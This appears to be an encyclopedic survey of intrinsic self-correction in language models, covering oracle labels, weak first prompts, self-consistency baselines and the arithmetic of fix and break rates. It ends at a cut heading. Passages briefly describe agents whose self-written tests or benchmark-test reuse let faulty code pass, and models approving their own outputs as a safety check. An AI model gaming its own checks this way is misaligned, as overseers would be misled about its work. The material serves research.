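# Self-correction and self-verification in language models without external feedback

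## What it means for a model to correct itself without outside help

In self-correction, a language model writes an answer, reviews it and then revises it. A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the text before it, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. One remedy is to ask the model to check its own work, which requires no second program or expert. Sometimes the model can rely only on the original question, its earlier answer and what it learned in training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this setting *intrinsic self-correction* in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

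The question matters because developers now build such checks into products. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents, programs such as Claude Code that use a language model to edit software over many steps, which write a change and then review their own pull request (the proposal to merge that change). Assistants with tools decide whether an action they have just proposed is safe, and some safety systems have a model approve its own output before the user sees it. The action often goes ahead only if the model approves it. A review that misses errors then gives false assurance, and one that reports errors where there are none spoils correct work.

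*External feedback* is any signal about an answer that comes from outside the model, such as a failed software test, a retrieved document, a critique by another model, or a person's objection. Many authors count correction with such help as self-correction too. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this broad sense and sorts studies by the source of the feedback. The sorting is necessary because a model that repairs a program after reading an error message has shown that it can use the message, but it might never have found the fault unaided.

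A review prompt can accidentally provide outside help. If it mentions a requirement that the original question left out, the model has received new information, and any improvement may come from that. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, therefore checked that their review prompts added no task information, hidden labels or constraints missing from the first prompt. It is less clear whether training counts as outside help. Kamoi and colleagues treat fine-tuning (further training on examples of correction) as a source of feedback, but after training, the model can still correct itself intrinsically, as long as nothing outside it comments on the answer at hand.

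### Three prompts and one arithmetic problem

The standard experiment uses three prompts in one conversation, so the model's input includes all the earlier text each time. Huang and colleagues give a full example with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The problem is to calculate how much Christina will spend on gift bags for a party. She has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. Each bag costs $2. She needs 0.75 × 16 = 12 bags, so she will spend $24.

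1. *Answer.* The experimenter asks the model to solve the problem and explain its reasoning. The model subtracted the four absent friends, which left 12, and then multiplied by 0.75 as well. It arrived at 9 bags and $18, having counted the absences twice.
2. *Review.* The next prompt reads "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model replied that it had made a mistake, took three quarters of 16 and got 12 bags and $24.
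3. *Answer again.* The last prompt asks for an improved answer based on the problems found. The model gave $24.

Some experimenters merge the review and the new answer into a single request. Stav and colleagues did this for logic puzzles and word games, but kept the review separate for harder reasoning questions, where they thought a written critique would help reveal gaps in the reasoning.

### Judging, locating, revising, stopping

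One pass through these prompts requires several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. The model has to judge whether the answer is right and, if it is wrong, locate the error and fix it without adding another. The process also needs a stopping condition.

In the gift-bag example, the model corrected its answer but misidentified its mistake. It judged correctly that $18 was wrong, then blamed its assumption of 0.75 bags per invited guest, a figure given in the problem. The actual error was the double subtraction. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that a model found its mistake, and researchers who want to know whether it did have to test that separately.

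The judge can make two kinds of error. In a *false acceptance* it passes a wrong answer, which then stays in place, and in a *false rejection* it fails a right answer, leaving it open to needless revision. The wording of the request can bias the judgement. "Find problems with your answer" presupposes that there are problems, so for some of their other models Huang and colleagues used a default prompt telling the model to assume that the answer could be correct or incorrect.

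A model that corrects itself over several rounds needs a rule for when to stop. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had the model alternate between feedback and revision for at most four rounds, stopping earlier if the feedback showed that the output was good enough. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) ran up to 15 rounds in which GPT-4 guessed a solution, judged it with a yes or no and, after a no, wrote a critique for the next attempt. A yes ended the loop. Without outside help, the decision to stop depends mostly on the model's own judgment of its output, so it is subject to the same errors. A single false acceptance ends the loop on a wrong answer, and a false rejection causes the model to rewrite a right one.

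### The four outcomes of a pass

An answer that is either right or wrong can go through the loop in four ways: wrong to right, right to wrong, right to right, or wrong to wrong. The gift-bag answer went from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues also show GPT-3.5-Turbo going from right to wrong on a problem that asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model first correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it multiplied the cost per day ($2.50) by the number of four-packs (15) and changed the answer to $37.50. In a third problem, about sheep in three cities, the model began its review by apologizing for a mistake, then repeated the same calculation and kept the correct total of 260.

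Wrong answers that stay wrong are the remaining outcome, and on hard questions they are often the largest group. They include answers that the model leaves alone and answers that it swaps for a different wrong one. Stav and colleagues report all four outcomes for several models of 2025 and 2026. One of their tests used 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Converted from percentages into questions, the results for Mistral Large 2512 were these:

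| | Right after the pass | Wrong after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the pass | 72 | 39 |
| Wrong before the pass | 34 | 255 |

The review corrected 34 wrong answers and made 39 right answers wrong, so accuracy fell only slightly, from 27.75% to 26.5%. The net change in accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction, so the two kinds of change need separate measures. The *fix rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that a review makes right, and the *break rate* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

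### Labels, verifiers and votes

Three other techniques often appear alongside intrinsic self-correction, and readers can easily mistake a gain from one of them for a gain from self-correction.

An *oracle label* is the known correct answer, used by an experimenter during the loop to decide whether the model should revise or stop. With such a label, the program running the experiment would have matched the yogurt answer of $75 to the label and stopped without asking for a review. Right answers cannot become wrong in this setup because the model is never asked to revise them. Kamoi and colleagues call the method unrealistic, since a person who already has the answer has no need to ask the model. This objection does not apply to using the answers afterwards to score the results, which is ordinary practice.

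A *sound verifier* is a program that accepts a solution only if it is correct. It needs rules for checking but not a known answer, so people can use it on problems nobody has solved. Stechly and colleagues chose their tasks because such programs exist for them. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach 24, and the verifier calculates the proposed expression and checks that it equals 24. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, the verifier checks every connection. For planning problems they used a program called VAL, which follows the proposed actions in order and confirms that each is permitted and that the goal is met at the end. Feedback from any of these programs is external. A language model asked to make the same checks in its own words is not a sound verifier, even where the rules are simple, because nothing guarantees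 that it applies them correctly.

*Self-consistency* means asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and taking the most frequent final answer without reviewing any of the answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish the method from self-correction because it doesn't revise any answer. But it is an alternative to self-correction, since the three model calls needed for a three-prompt pass could instead produce three independent answers to vote on.

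### Whose text is under review

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. An experimenter can write words into the model's turn that the model never produced. Text is *on-policy* for a model if the model has just produced it, and *off-policy* if somebody has inserted it into the context from elsewhere.

Inserted errors are better for finding out why self-correction fails, while a model's own errors are better for finding out how often it fails in deployment. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) mainly uses inserted errors, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. It places the same error in the model's own turn in one version of the test and in the user's message in another. A model that corrects the error in one place but not the other must have the knowledge to correct it. When a model overlooks an error of its own making, it is harder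 to rule out that it lacks the knowledge. But Khullar and colleagues warn that a deployed agent reviews what it has just written itself, so tests on fixed texts from other sources can overstate how well it will review in use.

The line between answering and reviewing is less clear in newer systems. A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, where it may mark a step as doubtful, go back and try another route. Tsui found that words such as "Wait" and "Hold on" are nearly absent from several common training sets for ordinary chat models but frequent in sets generated by reasoning models. Some self-correction may therefore happen before the first answer appears, and a review prompt then calls for a second round. Stav and colleagues mention this as a possible reason their strongest models gained little from the extra pass.

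### What the proposals of 2022 and 2023 hoped for

The early methods shared a premise that still shapes the debate. Kamoi and colleagues state it as the hypothesis that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them. Stechly and colleagues trace it to the classical observation in computer science that, for many problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. They doubt that this observation applies to language models, which they think may be doing something closer to approximate recall than to computation.

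In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied self-correction to harmful content. They had a model answer a harmful request, such as one for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticize its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated this with different principles and trained the model on the final revisions. They hoped to replace tens of thousands of human judgements about harm with about ten principles, and repeated revision made the answers progressively less harmful. However, recognizing that an answer is harmful is a different skill from finding an error in a calculation. Huang and colleagues, who are sceptical about self-correction in reasoning, accept that models can recognize harmful answers.

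Self-Refine, the method of Madaan and colleagues, made the broadest claim. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, they reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points without any training, but the gains differed sharply between tasks. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to the originals in 74.6% of cases. In mathematics, refinement raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. Since about a quarter of those answers were wrong, the feedback must have missed most of the errors.

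*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for agents that attempt a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the system keeps the last few accounts in the prompt for the next try. The method reached 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where GPT-4 had scored 80%, and Shinn and colleagues expected it to improve further as models grew more capable. But much of the feedback came from outside the model. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the system compared each attempt with the correct answer and passed the result to the model. This result is an oracle label, and when Huang and colleagues removed such labels, the gains disappeared.

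## Apparent gains from answer labels, weak first prompts and extra samples

Huang and colleagues tested whether earlier gains would persist without answer labels. They chose three question sets on which other researchers had reported large improvements, reproduced those improvements with the labels, and then ran the same prompts without the labels. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. For HotpotQA, they used the same 100 questions as Shinn and colleagues but made the model answer from memory.

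GPT-3.5-Turbo answered all of these. GPT-4, in the version OpenAI offered in August 2023, answered a random 200 from each of the two larger sets and the 100 from HotpotQA. Every run allowed at most two rounds of review. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, reviewed with labels | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
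| GPT-3.5, one round without labels | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds without labels | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, reviewed with labels | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, one round without labels | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, two rounds without labels | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases when the program around the model used the labels to check each answer before deciding whether to ask for a review. Without that check, accuracy never rose, and after two rounds it had fallen in all six. The check was the only difference between the two conditions, which used the same models and prompts.

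The evidence that self-correction brought no gain is stronger than the evidence for how much accuracy it lost. GPT-3.5 lost 0.8 points on GSM8K after one round, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.91 that Huang and colleagues measured over nine ordinary runs of an earlier version of the model. GPT-4's loss on CommonSenseQA after one round was five questions out of 200. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance, but the format probably explains much of it. Wrong options in that dataset tend to look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues also tried other review prompts on GSM8K, and none improved accuracy.

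### Why stopping on the label cannot lower accuracy

Under oracle stopping, only wrong answers go to review. If a share *a* of first answers is right and the reviews fix a share *f* of the others, the final accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*, which can't be less than *a*. Extra rounds can't lower accuracy either, since each answer leaves the loop as soon as it is right. Any process that occasionally changes a wrong answer to the right one will therefore show a gain.

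Huang and colleagues illustrated this with a guesser that doesn't read the question. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four, one of which is right. Two different guesses among those four will include the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 started at 75.8%, so guessing would raise its accuracy to 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that the model reached with labels.

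The 87.9% is calculated rather than measured, and assumes that the guesser never repeats an option. A guesser that picked any of the five options at random each time would correct 36% of the wrong answers and reach about 84.5%. With four guesses and no repeats, the score would be 100%.

The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 91.0%, well above the 85.5% that GPT-4 achieved. So on these questions, GPT-4's reviews did worse than ruling out the first answer and guessing among the rest, probably because GPT-4 often kept its first answer.

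Random guessing gives no useful baseline on GSM8K, because the answers are numbers and a random number is almost never right. With answer labels, GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points out of a possible 24.1, which shows that it could reach the right answer to about a third of the problems it had first got wrong. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of what a perfect checker could achieve. Such checkers exist for some tasks, such as the plan validators mentioned earlier and the tests that come with some programs. For a mathematics problem whose answer is unknown, the experiment gives an upper limit on what self-correction could achieve, but no evidence that it would reach that limit.

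### Where RCI and Reflexion used the labels

The review prompt in the gift-bag example comes from Kim, Baldi and McAleer's *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023). They tested their method, recursive criticism and improvement (RCI), with GPT-3.5-Turbo on eight sets of reasoning questions. The program used the answer labels to decide when to stop, ending the loop as soon as the answer matched the label and otherwise allowing up to two rounds. Accuracy rose on all eight sets, including from 77.95% to 85.43% on GSM8K and from 64.56% to 68.11% on CommonSenseQA.

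Kim and colleagues disclosed this rule and reported results without it in an appendix. Without the labels, accuracy fell on seven of the eight sets, including to 72.83% on GSM8K and 46.06% on CommonSenseQA. On the eighth, StrategyQA, it rose only from 48.42% to 48.81%. StrategyQA had shown the largest gain with labels, to 61.81%, but it consists of yes-or-no questions, so under oracle stopping a program that switched every wrong answer would have scored 100%.

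The computer tasks in the paper's title were a separate experiment, in which an agent clicked and typed on simulated web pages. The agent criticized its plan once, then reworded each action until it matched one of the permitted formats. This format check is a limited form of outside feedback, since it can show that a command is executable but not that it is the right one. The agent's success on these tasks is therefore a different kind of evidence from the reasoning scores, and the answer labels do not undermine it.

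Reflexion, the method of Shinn and colleagues, used the answer labels on HotpotQA both to tell the model that an attempt had failed and to choose which questions the agent would retry. The agent could keep trying a question until it had failed three times in a row. When the experimenters supplied the relevant passages, GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80% on 100 questions. Shinn and colleagues describe the agent as correcting mistakes without access to the true answer. The model never saw the text of the answer, but because of the labels it didn't have to judge whether its own answers were right.

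In their controls, agents that retried their failed questions without a written reflection solved none of them. Showing the model its previous attempt helped, and adding a reflection on that attempt gained a further 8 points. A model that has been told its answer is wrong can apparently use its own diagnosis, which supports the claim that models have more difficulty judging answers than revising them.

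The programming half of Reflexion contains something close to a test of intrinsic self-correction. Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt 50 difficult problems in the programming language Rust, and removed the self-written tests and the written reflection in turn:

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

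Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program already worked, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs. The difference between 60% and 52% is only four problems, but it is in the same direction as the results of Huang and colleagues.

Even with tests, the results depended on how good the tests were. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. Programs that passed all of the model's own tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, where Reflexion did best. The agent stopped when its tests passed, so faulty tests led it to submit faulty programs.

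### First prompts that ask for less than the task requires

Self-Refine used no labels to decide when to stop, but its first prompt for the dialogue task asked for a weak reply. The prompt listed desirable traits of a reply, but its entry for "Interesting" specified that the response should be "not interesting", and it also asked for a reply that was not very engaging. The feedback prompt then scored the reply on both traits. Kamoi and colleagues found this in the prompts that Madaan and colleagues had published. The judges who preferred GPT-4's refined replies were therefore comparing them with replies that the model had been told to make dull.

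Kamoi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a task where the model had to turn a positive review into a negative one. Some examples in the first prompt only softened the praise, for instance from very positive to positive, while all the examples in the revision prompt went from positive to negative. The revision prompt therefore gave the model a better description of the task.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of such a gap on CommonGen-Hard, a task in which the model writes a coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The score is the share of those concepts that appear in the text. Self-Refine's first prompt didn't explicitly tell the model to use all of them, but in the feedback step the model had to identify the missing ones. Madaan and colleagues had reported that Self-Refine raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues used the same prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo,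 the score rose from 53.0% to 61.1%.

Huang and colleagues then wrote a new first prompt asking for a paragraph that "includes *ALL* of the above concepts". One call with this prompt scored 81.8%, and refining those texts with Self-Refine's prompts, at seven calls each, lowered the score to 75.1%. They say they wrote the prompt casually and did not tune it, which makes the comparison more damaging to Self-Refine. The original improvement had come from an instruction that could have been included in the first prompt.

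A weak prompt is harder to identify when the goal is harmlessness. In Constitutional AI, the first prompt didn't tell the model to avoid harmful content, but the later ones did. Kamoi and colleagues consider this an unfair start, because such an instruction is easy to add. Huang and colleagues are more lenient. They think it may be hard to get a completely safe answer by instruction alone, and that a detailed check of the finished text can catch problems the instruction didn't prevent. The two views are compatible, but measuring how much the later check contributes requires an experiment that begins with a good safety instruction.

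The first step can also lack information that is used later to correct the answer. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of RARR, a method that searches the web for evidence against an answer the model has written without searching. If the final answer is better than the first, the improvement may come entirely from the search, which the model could have done before answering. That may not matter to a reader who only cares about the final answer.

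### Spending the same number of calls on a vote

In Huang and colleagues' setup, one round of review takes three model calls and two rounds take five. Even when review does improve on the first answer, self-consistency with the same number of calls may improve on it more.

Huang and colleagues made this comparison for *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Yilun Du and colleagues had proposed the method earlier in 2023 and reported gains on 100 GSM8K questions. Huang and colleagues ran it on the full test set with the same prompts, three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo and two rounds of debate. With a single answer per question, the model scored 76.7%.

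| Responses per question | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate beat a single answer by more than six points, but voting among nine independent answers gained almost twice as much. The second round of debate added nothing to the first. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as a way for the models to reach agreement among several answers than as correction. Debate may have gained less than voting because copies of a model stop being independent once they have read each other's work, so a persuasive error can spread. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

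Ordinary self-correction does worse in this comparison. Using three calls for a vote raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, while using three for one round of review lowered a slightly later version's accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%.

The number of calls is a rough measure of cost, because a review prompt includes the whole earlier conversation and a fresh attempt does not. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest reporting either calls or tokens, the short pieces of text that providers usually charge for. Voting also needs answers that can be matched, which is easy with numbers and hard with essays. For outputs that are hard to match, Kamoi and colleagues suggest generating several candidates and having a verifier choose the best.

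Stav and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026 and found large gains without answer labels on Boolean satisfiability, where the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Mistral Large 2512 rose from 34.62% to 64.96%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.64% to 93.59%. These figures are good evidence that a second pass can improve a first answer on such problems. But Stav and colleagues note that they did not try self-consistency or any other use of extra samples. Several fresh attempts, or one longer attempt with an instruction to check the formula before answering, might have done as well.

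### The conditions for a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues trace much of the confusion to papers that make one claim and test another. They separate three claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

| Claim | What the first answer needs | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The model can correct itself using its own abilities | A strong prompt, with the same model and information as the review | First and final answers |
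| The model can correct itself with outside information | The best use of that information that is possible before answering | First and final answers |
| The whole procedure beats other methods | No special requirement | The final answer and strong alternatives at similar cost |

A study can pass one of these tests and fail another. A study with a weak first prompt can still show that the whole procedure works better than the alternatives, if it compares the procedure with good ones. A study that uses oracle labels fails all three tests. Using a code interpreter only in the review stage is usually fair, because it is seldom easy to use one before any code exists.

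When Kamoi and colleagues applied these conditions to papers published up to May 2024, they found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. The exception was tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering, such as producing a list whose items the model can verify one at a time. They also accepted that reliable outside feedback works, and that fine-tuning can work, though many of the studies that trained models to give feedback used over 100,000 examples. The survey covers a short period in a fast-moving field, so its findings apply only to the methods and models of that time, but its conditions can also be applied to later work.

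Kamoi and colleagues also set conditions for negative results. They argue that researchers should try strong review prompts before claiming that a model cannot correct itself, and they observe that most studies, including the one by Huang and colleagues, used simple ones. Huang and colleagues had already argued that searching for a review prompt that works on a given benchmark brings in feedback from people or examples, and that the same effort could have gone into the first prompt. Both points are sound, and a researcher can address them by tuning the first prompt and the review prompt equally hard on one set of questions, then testing them unchanged on another.

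Choices that look like technical details raise the same concern. In the first table, GPT-4's score on HotpotQA is unchanged after one round and six points lower after two, so an experimenter who looks at both results and reports only the better one can hide the drop. The choice of model version also matters. Huang and colleagues avoided an earlier release of GPT-3.5-Turbo because it almost always judged its first answer to be correct, so its scores would have changed little in either direction.

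Shinn and colleagues point out a similar leak in earlier methods for repairing code on benchmarks. If the repair loop runs the benchmark's own tests and the experimenter then scores the program with those tests, the model has had several attempts at passing them. Reflexion avoids this problem by having the model write its own tests.

A reader who meets a new claim that a model has corrected itself can check most of this from the methods section and the appendix:

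1. Find the rule that ends the loop or selects answers for review. If it uses the answer key, treat the score as an upper limit.
2. For multiple-choice questions with such a rule, work out what blind guessing without repeats would score.
3. Put the first prompt and the review prompt side by side. Any requirement, example or search result that appears only in the second belongs in the first as well.
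4. Add up the calls or tokens and look for a vote, or a choice among fresh samples, at the same cost.
5. For code, check whether the tests inside the loop are also the tests that produce the score.
6. See which questions the researchers used to choose the prompts, the number of rounds and the model version.
7. Convert the gain from a percentage into a number of questions, and compare it with the variation between repeated runs.

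## The arithmetic of fixing and breaking answers

The effect of one review pass on accuracy depends on the fix rate, the break rate and the accuracy of the first answers. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the fix rate and *b* the break rate. Wrong answers make up 1 − *p* of the total, so fixing a share *f* of them adds (1 − *p*)*f* to the accuracy. Right answers make up *p*, so breaking a share *b* of them takes away *pb*. The result is

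change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*

The pass therefore helps only if *f*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of right answers for every wrong one. The two sides are equal at the break-even accuracy, *p* = *f*/(*f* + *b*). The pass raises a model's accuracy if it starts below this point and lowers it if it starts above.

Suppose a self-correction pass fixes 20% of a model's wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones. The two effects cancel out if the model starts at 80% accuracy. A model that starts at 50% gains 7.5 points, while one that starts at 95% loses 3.75, because the pass adds 1 point by fixing wrong answers and removes 4.75 by breaking right ones.

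The requirement is much harder to meet at high accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the model fixes every error.

A low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain either. In the Mistral Large 2512 results given earlier, the fix rate was 34 out of 289, or 11.8%, and the break rate was 39 out of 111, or 35.1%. At those rates, fixes and breaks cancel out when the starting accuracy is about 25%, and the model started at 27.75%.

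### Measured rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for 11 models on six datasets. They asked each question, showed the model its answer and asked the question again. Their "Confidence Level" is one minus the break rate, and their "Critique Score" is the fix rate. The break-even column below follows from their figures, and all numbers are percentages:

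| Model and questions | First accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 81.3 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 88.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 95.7 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 85.0 | 52.9 | 18.3 | 74.3 | 77.4 |

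On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same break-even accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained accuracy because it started below that level, and GPT-4 Turbo, which started above it, lost accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's fix rate on GSM8K is uncertain because it is based on only about 32 wrong answers, out of the 500 questions Yang and colleagues tested. Its fix rate was highest on CommonsenseQA, where it also lost the most accuracy.

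Yang and colleagues express the final accuracy as *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, which is the same formula rearranged. It would fit any data exactly, including theirs, because it only counts which answers changed. It becomes a prediction when someone measures the rates on one set of questions and applies them to another. Reitich tried this with arithmetic problems, in a variant where the model saw a worked solution before answering again. The rates predicted accuracy well on new problems of the same kind, but rates averaged over all problems could mispredict it when the mix of simple and complex problems changed.

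The rates also depend on the prompt. For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues compared repeating the question with using a prompt that began "Are you sure?" With the second prompt, the fix rate rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the break rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. Given a first accuracy of 71.0%, these higher rates imply a final accuracy of about 69%, compared with 78.1% for the repeated question. A prompt suggesting that the answer was probably correct lowered both rates.

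Training can make this trade-off extreme. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When every example showed a wrong answer being corrected, the model learned to reverse almost every answer. It fixed 98.9% of its wrong answers but broke 98.7% of its right ones, and accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. When the training data also included examples where a right answer stayed the same, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.0%.

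*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) evaluated 29 models with publicly available weights on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. The second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and dataset, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

Two of Zhang's results show how much initial accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model broke 19.1% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it started at 17.4%. The 70B model broke only 5.4% of its right answers but lost 1.1 points because it started at 89.3%.

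The smaller model's gain should be treated with some caution. Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the slightly older Llama3-8B on GSM8K, so a first score of 17.4% suggests that the first prompt or the scoring lowered the result. Zhang could also recheck only two of the 82 combinations, having no answer-by-answer records for the rest.

When a paper reports only the accuracy before and after a pass, readers can't calculate the fix rate or the break rate. Reitich works out the possible range of both rates for GPT-4 in the GSM8K test by Huang and colleagues, where its right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. GPT-4 could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, fixed all nine and broken 17, or anything in between. The break rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, while the fix rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

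### The judge's part and the reviser's part

Some systems separate the judge, which flags answers it considers wrong, from the reviser, which rewrites only the flagged ones. Each rate is then a product of two others:

- The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, multiplied by the share of those that the reviser makes right.
- The break rate is the share of right answers that the judge flags, multiplied by the share of those that the reviser makes wrong.

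*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives this decomposition for a system that supplies the reviser with a correct reference value, a form of external feedback. Without that value, the reviser can succeed only as often as the model would get the fact right on another try. The model would almost never get an obscure fact right if it had never learned it, so a better judge would flag more errors without raising accuracy.

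When errors are rare, even a fairly good judge can flag more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the model is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the judge flags 35 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 right answers, so only 35 of its 130 flags, about 27%, are correct. If the model were right half the time, 350 of the same judge's 400 flags would be correct, or 87.5%.

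Suppose the reviser fixes 40% of the wrong answers it receives and breaks 20% of the right ones. If the model answers 1,000 questions with 95% accuracy, and the judge catches 70% of the errors and rejects 10% of the right answers, the reviser fixes 14 answers and breaks 19. A judge that caught 90% of errors would raise the fixes to 18, still fewer than the breaks. Halving the false rejection rate to 5% instead would reduce the breaks to 9.5 on average, fewer than the 14 fixes. For a model that is usually right, avoiding false rejections can matter more than catching additional errors.

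### Repeating the pass

If the rates stay constant, repeated passes move accuracy towards *f*/(*f* + *b*), the same value as the break-even accuracy. Each pass multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *f* − *b*. With a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 5%, that factor is 0.75 and the limit is 80%:

| First accuracy | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 5 passes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
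| 50% | 57.5% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 80% |
| 95% | 91.25% | 88.4% | 83.6% | 80% |

At the limit, each pass still fixes 4% of all answers and breaks another 4%, so the score stays the same even though individual answers keep changing.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and compared it with five rounds of self-correction. They calculated each accuracy curve from the first answers and a single round, so the later rounds tested the model's predictions. The language models included Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and the datasets included GSM8K and BoolQ. In their plots, the measured accuracy follows the calculated curves closely. However, they ran only some of the 64 possible combinations of language model and dataset and gave no numerical measure of the error.

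They also replaced Llama3-8B's first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy converged on the same value each time, as the mathematical model predicts. With the "Are you sure?" prompt on GSM8K, the limit was below the starting accuracy, so accuracy fell towards it. Using answer labels sets the break rate to zero, which raises the limit to 100%, and the measured curves for Llama3-8B matched this prediction.

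The language model saw only its latest answer in each round, which made constant rates more plausible. In a conversation that keeps all the earlier attempts, the model sees more text at the third review than at the first, so the rates may change. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same kind of mathematical model to work out when further rounds help, and it also assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on whether the previous one was right.

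Differences between questions can also make the rates change from round to round. Suppose no right answers break, and half of the wrong answers are to questions the model has a 40% chance of getting right in each round, while the other half are to questions it can never answer. The fix rate is 20% in the first round, 15% in the second and about 11% in the third, because the questions it can never answer make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Someone who assumed the rate would stay at 20% would predict that the model eventually fixes every error, but it would never fix half of them.

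Yang and colleagues go too far when they write that, because accuracy can't pass the limit, their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". A model that starts at 81.3% can still improve if its limit is 88.5%, and their own experiments show that a different prompt can move the limit.

### Accuracy on a single question

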